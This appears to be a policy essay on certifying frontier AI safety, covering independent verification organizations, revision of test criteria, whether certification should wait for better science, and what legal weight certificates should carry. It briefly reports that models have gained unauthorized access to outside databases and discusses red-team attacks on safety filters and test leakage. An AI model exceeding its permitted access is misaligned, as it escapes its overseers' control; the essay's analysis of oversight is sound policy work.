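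Several conditions make this possible. Researchers can compare the ratings with real crashes. Anders Kullgren and colleagues did so with Swedish police records in 2010 and found that people in five-star cars had about a 23 percent lower risk of death or serious injury than people in two-star cars. Carmakers also have time to respond, since a car takes years to design and usually stays on sale for several more. The danger is fairly stable, because a concrete wall doesn't adapt to a car's weak points. And a car with no stars can still be sold if it meets the separate minimum in European law, so Euro NCAP can raise its standards without forcing any car off the market.

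Frontier AI has no equivalent crash record, its product cycles are shorter, and its dangers change. Whether failing a test blocks a model's release depends on the law. A California IVO could fail a model without blocking its release, so it could set strict tests. If a government required a certificate for release, each tougher test could take a product off the market, and developers would fight it much harder.

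Some of Euro NCAP's practices would still transfer. A certificate could state the year and version of the tests, as in "biological misuse safeguards, 2026 tests, version 2." The June draft of SB 813 would have required the commission to publish the date it adopted each standard and the date of the latest revision, but the signed law does not require this. Certifiers could also announce the level of protection they will expect next year, but they should keep the exact questions and attacks secret, because a developer could train its model on them.

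### Criteria and the pace of releases

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and announced Mythos 5.2 in November, so two months is a reasonable working estimate of the time between a leading developer's releases. Suppose Congress had enacted the July text of the FRONTIER Act on January 1, 2027. Suppose also that the government licensed the first available IVO three months after issuing its rules, and that everyone otherwise took all the time allowed.

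| Step | Date | Models released since enactment |
|---|---|---|
| First rules on frameworks and IVO licenses | End of June 2027 | 3 |
| First IVO licensed | End of September 2027 | 4 |
| Frameworks published | January 1, 2028 | 6 |
| First yearly review of the framework rules | End of June 2028 | 9 |
| Very large developers must have an IVO | End of September 2028 | 10 |
| First IVO report | End of March 2029 | 13 |

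Officials and IVOs could move faster than this, and probably would after a serious incident. Other proposals have similar delays. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect after 18 months, or nine releases. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given the pace of AI.

Once the system was running, three models would come out between six-monthly reports. If they came out one, three and five months after a report, newer models would have replaced the first two before the next report arrived. The bill partly solves this by requiring IVOs to file supplemental reports within seven days. The developer then has 21 days to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. The whole process takes at most about four weeks, which is less than the two months between releases.

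The rules would change far more slowly. If a discovery came at a random point in the year, the next annual review would be six months away, on average. If officials then needed eight months to draft a revision, take comments and answer them, the new rule would arrive 14 months after the discovery, or seven models later. In the worst case, the rule would arrive after 20 months and ten models.

The level of protection developers must provide shouldn't change with every release, so an annual review is adequate for setting it, but much too slow for updating a list of tests or known attacks. Regulators could set the level of protection by rule and let IVOs add tests within days. When a new attack affects every developer, federal law also lets an agency skip the usual public comment for good cause. An emergency requirement adopted this way could lapse after six months unless the agency confirmed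 it through the ordinary procedure.

### Who benefits from revision

Developers would reasonably dislike a criterion that could change at any time. A company might spend months building a filter to pass one test, then face another test that needs a different filter. The July bill would give developers at least 180 days' notice before a change in its size thresholds took effect. That is fair for a rule about which companies the law covers, but if a new criterion for a newly discovered jailbreak required the same notice, attackers could use the jailbreak against three successive models before the criterion took effect.

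Frequent changes to the criteria also make it harder to tell whether safety is improving. If 80 percent of models passed in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027, the models could have become less safe or the test could have become harder. Certifiers could find out which by running both years' tests on the same few models, as exam boards do to compare old and new papers, though this would cost more.

Each round of revision gives companies another chance to influence the criteria, and large developers can afford to send experts to every round. The rival companies' engineers in California's working groups may expose one another's self-serving proposals, but their employers all benefit from cheap tests. Regulatory capture can also make rules too strict, if a leading developer argues for a requirement that it already meets and smaller rivals can't.

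Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. Yet Anthropic has also recommended a lower compute threshold that would probably cover more of its own models. A company's reputation for caution is therefore a poor guide to any particular proposal it makes.

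Public procedure offers some protection against capture. The FRONTIER Act's regulations would have to go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, considers objections and explains its final decision. Opponents can then challenge that decision in court. An IVO that changed its own tests would do none of this. The California Chamber of Commerce's worry about standards made outside normal safeguards applies especially to revisions, because each may be too small to attract attention. IVOs could reduce the problem by publishing every change with a reason and letting outsiders object after it takes effect.

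Criteria also become harder to drop once people benefit from them. After companies have hired staff to produce a report and auditors have begun earning fees for checking it, both have reasons to keep it even if it turns out to be useless. *Trust but Verify* warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond to AI too early.

### Who may loosen a criterion

European regulators faced this question after the Volkswagen scandal, when they began testing diesel cars on the road. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 milligrams per kilometer. In 2016 the European Commission allowed new models to emit 168 milligrams in the road test at first (2.1 times the limit) and 120 later (1.5 times). Both allowances were meant to cover measurement error in the portable instruments, and the first also gave carmakers time to redesign their cars.

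Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax a limit that legislators had set. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to sue, without deciding whether the Commission had acted lawfully. The two reasons for the allowances were measurement error and carmakers' need for time. Only measurement error means that a car that tests over the limit might actually comply. Carmakers' need for time is a reason to postpone enforcement, which regulators could have done openly.

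The FRONTIER Act would give the power to loosen criteria to several different people.

| What changes | Who could loosen it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's framework | The developer | A published justification within 30 days after a material change, and the federal minimum requirements |
| The minimum requirements for frameworks | The Under Secretary | Public comment and possible court review |
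| An IVO's tests | The IVO | Its approved plan, and the risk of losing its license |
| The definition of acceptable risk | Congress | A new law |

The developer's power to change its framework is the most worrying, because the developer can explain the change afterward. A developer that dropped a commitment because of competition, as Anthropic did in February, could release a model before the public learned why. The bill could instead require the justification, and the IVO's opinion of it, 30 days before a weaker framework takes effect. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, which is the opposite of a sensible safeguard.

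Criteria should generally be easier to tighten than to loosen where a mistake could kill many people. But if tests could be added and never removed, assessors would eventually spend most of their time on useless ones. Regulators should therefore let an IVO drop a faulty test quickly if another covers the same danger. Anthropic's DNA task may be one such test. Reducing the protection itself should require evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the change.

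Suppose developers ask to cut the 200 hours of attacks in the biology example to 100. IVO records list 20 serious flaws, only one of which took specialists more than 100 hours to find. This suggests the shorter test would miss 5 percent of flaws, but with so few cases the true share could be as high as 22 percent. The records also leave out every flaw that takes more than 200 hours to find. A regulator should want many more cases and some longer searches before agreeing. A foreign rival's use of a 50-hour test wouldn't support the cut, because it doesn't show how many flaws a shorter search misses. By contrast, one serious flaw that a second team had reproduced after hour 250 might be enough to justify raising the requirement to 300 hours.

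## Should certification wait until the science is better?

A poor certification criterion can be hard to fix later, because companies and auditors get used to it and legislatures move on to other business. Some people therefore want governments to wait until researchers know what to require. Others reply that nobody will pay for that research until the law creates a demand for it. A third group would start with the parts that auditors can already check. American developers will soon be buying some kind of assessment anyway, because the White House has told them to hire outside auditors by December 31. Governments can still decide how much depends on the results.

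### The case for waiting

The trade groups that called California's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" also described what it would need. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted certified professionals who face legal consequences for negligence, who must keep clients' secrets, and whose reports courts and shareholders can judge against clear standards. Accounting has all of these safeguards, but a developer hiring an AI auditor today can count on very few of them.

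British officials reached a similar view even though they want the industry to grow. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that more than 524 companies sell AI assurance in the country, but says the quality of their work is unclear. The government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying procedures such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It judged the market "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of the last two. It chose to begin with individual assessors, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills they need.

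One of the government's reasons applies directly to frontier AI. Best practice is still emerging, so certifying a procedure may suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Certification also makes a procedure harder to change. The roadmap cites an international scheme for the security of computer products, under which certification takes six months to a year on average. A leading AI developer might release three to six models in that time.

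The roadmap didn't consider certificates for AI products, so the British government has not taken a position on certifying frontier models. But California's plan to designate IVOs is a form of accreditation, which British officials thought premature. California's agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria, so the two governments may disagree more about whether a deadline will improve the market than about its current state.

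Some of the best evidence for waiting comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, although Amodei no longer recommends waiting. He writes in a footnote that Anthropic has several times run into the same problem when giving itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work (presumably an illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature could amend a law.

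Market-minded critics also worry about who gets to certify. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautiously welcomed the 2025 version of the bill because it was voluntary, but warned against deciding too early what developers should expect and who should judge them. It cites FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and gradually acquired powers much like a government agency's. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government had reviewed the decision. California's IVOs will have no power to punish anyone, which removes most of the legal concern, but the commercial concern remains because the first organizations a state designates will help to decide what customers think an assessment should contain.

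If certification waits for better science, nobody can say when the wait should end. Researchers who spend two years validating a test will have validated it on models that few people still use. Leaving the work to established standards bodies, as the Chamber of Commerce prefers, wouldn't set an end date either, because legislators don't control when those bodies finish. A disaster might also end the wait. Anthropic warned in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that a major accident would probably lead to hasty rules that were stifling and ineffective. Even when Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits, he wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

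### What Europe postponed

The European Union has tried waiting for standards. Under its AI Act, rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2026, legislators adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed these rules to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws by a year, to August 2, 2028.

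According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, an earlier proposal would have started the countdown to the deadline only when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. That would have given companies whose engineers help write the standards a reason to write them slowly. Fixed dates remove most of this incentive, although legislators have already postponed a deadline once and could do so again. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing.

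The sixteen-month delay also lets more systems permanently avoid the rules. A company that has already sold a high-risk system when the rules start to apply can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This would matter less for frontier models, which developers replace quickly, than for hospital or hiring software that stays in use for years.

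Europe did not postpone its rules for frontier developers, even though no formal standard exists for them either. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. They also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A general image generator can be exempt if its provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

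The legislators who delayed one set of duties because standards were lacking also wrote an adequacy test that had no supporting standard. They said the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need. Investigators can at least see whether a system produces these images, which makes the test easier to apply than one for biological weapons. But the example shows that governments don't always wait for standards to be finished.

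### The case for starting now

In her Washington Examiner essay, Hadfield treats the lack of good tests as a reason to license private verifiers. She considers the alternative of funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to run the tests, but replies that somebody first has to build the science quickly and then rebuild it as models improve. She writes that tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and "a rounding error" into overseeing it.

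Assurance practitioners agree that law creates demand for their work, though they have an interest in saying so. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance practitioners and other experts, who named regulation and market forces as the likely drivers of a real profession. Some also complained that standards can narrow what an assessor looks at, and the interviewees disagreed about who should certify assessors.

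The weakness in Hadfield's argument is that a legal duty creates demand for certificates, not necessarily for good tests. New York's bias audits and Gujarat's pollution audits both had paying customers. A government that wants better tests can also pay for them directly. Britain has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and its National Physical Laboratory and AI Security Institute lead the related work on measurement, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. But £11 million would buy only about ten assessments at AAL-2, so Hadfield is right that public money on this scale won't build the science quickly.

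Amodei bases his argument on the danger rather than the market. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here." His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* likewise says models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

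His view changed less than it appears to have, because Anthropic already expected in 2024 that third-party testing would become a legal requirement. It wanted work to start at once because the testing system would take so long to build. It proposed practice runs, followed by a quick automated screen that would rarely miss a danger and a slower expert test of any model the screen flagged. It also worried about ending up with a test that was easy to administer but didn't measure safety.

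The new evidence shows that the risks are real, but not that anyone can tell when safeguards against them are good enough. Cyberattack capability is the easiest to test, since a working attack on a piece of software proves that the model can produce one. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow," and tests for those risks rely on proxies. His evidence therefore supports compulsory testing more strongly than safety certification.

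Anthropic's legislative proposal partly reflects this difference. Within six months of enactment, developers would have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would say whether the information was adequate, the analysis rigorous, and the redactions justified, and which conclusions it disputed. It could do this without declaring a model safe. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risk, and officials would still need a way to decide what is unacceptable.

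### Starting with less

*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policies, while one that acts too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. It proposes first checking what developers disclose, then using the results to write better rules, an approach that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and his coauthors want California to go beyond disclosure by strengthening its capacity for assessment and making sure it hears about serious incidents.

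Certifying whether developers keep their promises is attractive because auditors could do most of the work now. They would gain experience and access, and a mistake about whether a developer kept a promise does less damage than one about whether its model is safe.

But compliance checks give companies a reason to make only promises they are sure to keep. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* raises this problem about New York's frontier AI law. If companies did this, the evidence that lawmakers were waiting for would also become misleading. A developer that broke four of its 40 commitments one year could drop those four and report perfect compliance the next. An official who looked only at the compliance rate would think that safety had improved.

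The checking could also be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce its transparency act only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the state's own policy report, which pointed to tobacco companies' distortion of what the public knew about smoking and concluded that transparency alone was not enough.

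Both problems would be smaller if assessors recorded their doubts about adequacy from the start, even while the law required them to judge only compliance. In the biology example, the auditor could pass the developer for paying for 200 hours of attacks, but note that only 50 of them tested the final filters. After two years, a legislature would have a list of the gaps that assessors kept finding and could turn the clearest ones into requirements. It should schedule that review in advance, because an industry comfortable with compliance audits won't ask for anything harder.

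### A government evaluator for five developers

All of this assumes that private organizations will do the assessing. Khan (2026) questions that assumption in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law. Governments license private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, as the United States does for the security of cloud services its agencies buy. But there are only about five frontier developers. Khan thinks government evaluators might be quicker to set up than a new private industry and easier to keep independent, since the companies under assessment wouldn't pay them. Government evaluators could also use classified intelligence about weapons.

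A rough calculation supports Khan on cost. If five developers each release a model every two months, evaluators have 30 models a year to examine. At $1.5 million per model, this would cost $45 million a year, less than half of the $100 million a year that the June draft of the federal bill authorized. Twenty-five full-time specialists would be enough to assign five people to each model for two months.

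Hiring those 25 people would be harder than paying for the tests. Most people who could do the work are at AI companies, on salaries the government can't match, and many would expect to go back. Khan also doubts that an agency could build several immature sciences at once. OpenAI's plan would make this worse, because a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, which would be most likely when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

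Governments are not always neutral either. The federal order against Claude Fable 5 set off a dispute over whether officials had the evidence to justify it, and Amodei wants any power to block models to come with protection against political favoritism. Several private evaluators might also try different methods, whereas a single agency would settle on its own method. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private evaluation would be reasonable if the number of models and internal uses grows. Officials could begin with biological and cyber risks, where they have secret information that private firms lack, and leave other subjects to IVOs. Stan reports that Europe is also building public expertise and appointed 60 independent experts in June.

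Khan warns against passing the quick parts of a law before the slow ones. Congress could cancel state AI laws in a day, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. Definitions also take time. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

### Whether an early start delays something better

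People who disagree about when to start certification often agree that today's tests are weak, but they differ on how quickly the tests will improve and whether early rules would speed up or slow that improvement. Suppose a weak scheme could start now and cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 10 percent, while a better one, ready in three years, would cut it by 50 percent. Over those three years, the weak scheme would prevent a total of 30 percent of one year's risk. But if companies and auditors became attached to it and delayed its replacement, each year of delay would add 40 percent of a year's risk. Starting early would therefore do more harm than good if it delayed the better scheme by more than nine months.

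If the early start instead attracted enough money and talent to bring the better scheme forward by a year, the total gain would be 70 percent of a year's risk. Nobody knows which effect would be larger for frontier AI. That probably depends on how the early scheme is written, and especially on whether it has an end date and whether anyone profits from keeping it unchanged.

### When a weak certificate is worse than none

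Whether a weak certificate is better than none depends on what people stop doing once they have it. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Officials examining the models themselves would catch five of the ten, and a weak certifier would catch three. If officials relied on the certifier and stopped examining models, seven dangerous models would get through instead of five. If they kept examining them, and the two checks were independent, three or four would get through.

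Weak certificates can also attract the companies that least deserve them. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Edelman found no such pattern for the Better Business Bureau's seal, which was harder to get. Frontier developers are too few and too well known for quite the same thing to happen, but the developer with the weakest safeguards would still have the most reason to seek an easy certificate.

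### Legal weight and the strength of the evidence

The harm from a weak certificate also grows with its legal effect. When a certificate is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit, the court can discover that it was worthless. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate would have defeated the lawsuit before the court could find this out. This suggests that if certification begins before the science is ready, a certificate should gain legal weight only as the evidence behind it gets stronger.

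American law on medical devices has roughly tied manufacturers' protection from lawsuits to the depth of the regulator's review. In 1996 the Supreme Court let patients sue over a device that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared because it was similar to an older one, a review that took about 20 hours on average. In 2008 the court blocked most such lawsuits over devices that had passed the agency's full review for safety and effectiveness, which took about 1,200 hours. The court was interpreting a statute, not applying a general theory of evidence. Europe makes a similar distinction for AI. A company that follows a formal European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers, but following a code of practice creates no such presumption.

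The principle needs limits. Strong evidence for the wrong claim shouldn't protect anyone. An IVO might prove beyond doubt how much computing power a developer used, but that wouldn't show whether the developer's filters work. Protection should also end when the evidence goes out of date. After the 2008 ruling, courts dismissed many lawsuits over a Medtronic defibrillator wire that turned out to fracture inside patients, because the FDA had approved the wire through the full review. A frontier model's safeguards could fail much sooner after an assessment.

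Weak evidence of danger can be enough to justify a short delay to a release, but immunity from lawsuits should require strong evidence of safety. If a government needed strong evidence before it could delay a release, it could almost never act against a catastrophic risk, because the evidence for and against such risks is weak. A delay of a few weeks can be reversed if the worry proves unfounded, but people injured by a model can't recover the right to sue if a certificate has taken it away.

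Developers can fairly object that few of them will volunteer for assessment if early certificates bring them almost no benefit and a critical report can be used against them in court. Some would also ask assessors to deliver bad news by telephone to avoid a written record. When a company repairs a hazard after an accident, American courts generally don't let the injured person use the repair to prove that the company was negligent, because otherwise companies might leave hazards in place. A legislature could similarly say that a flaw that a developer promptly reports and fixes doesn't by itself prove negligence. That would reward honesty without requiring anyone to certify that the model is safe. It probably wouldn't persuade the least careful developers to take part, so assessment would have to be compulsory for them.

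For the IVO in the biology example, this would mean a modest certificate. A court could hear that specialists had spent 200 hours trying to get past the released filters and failed, and the injured person's lawyers could ask what the specialists had tried. The court shouldn't presume from this that the developer had been careful, because nobody has yet shown that safeguards that withstand 200 hours of testing lead to fewer attacks than safeguards that withstand 50.
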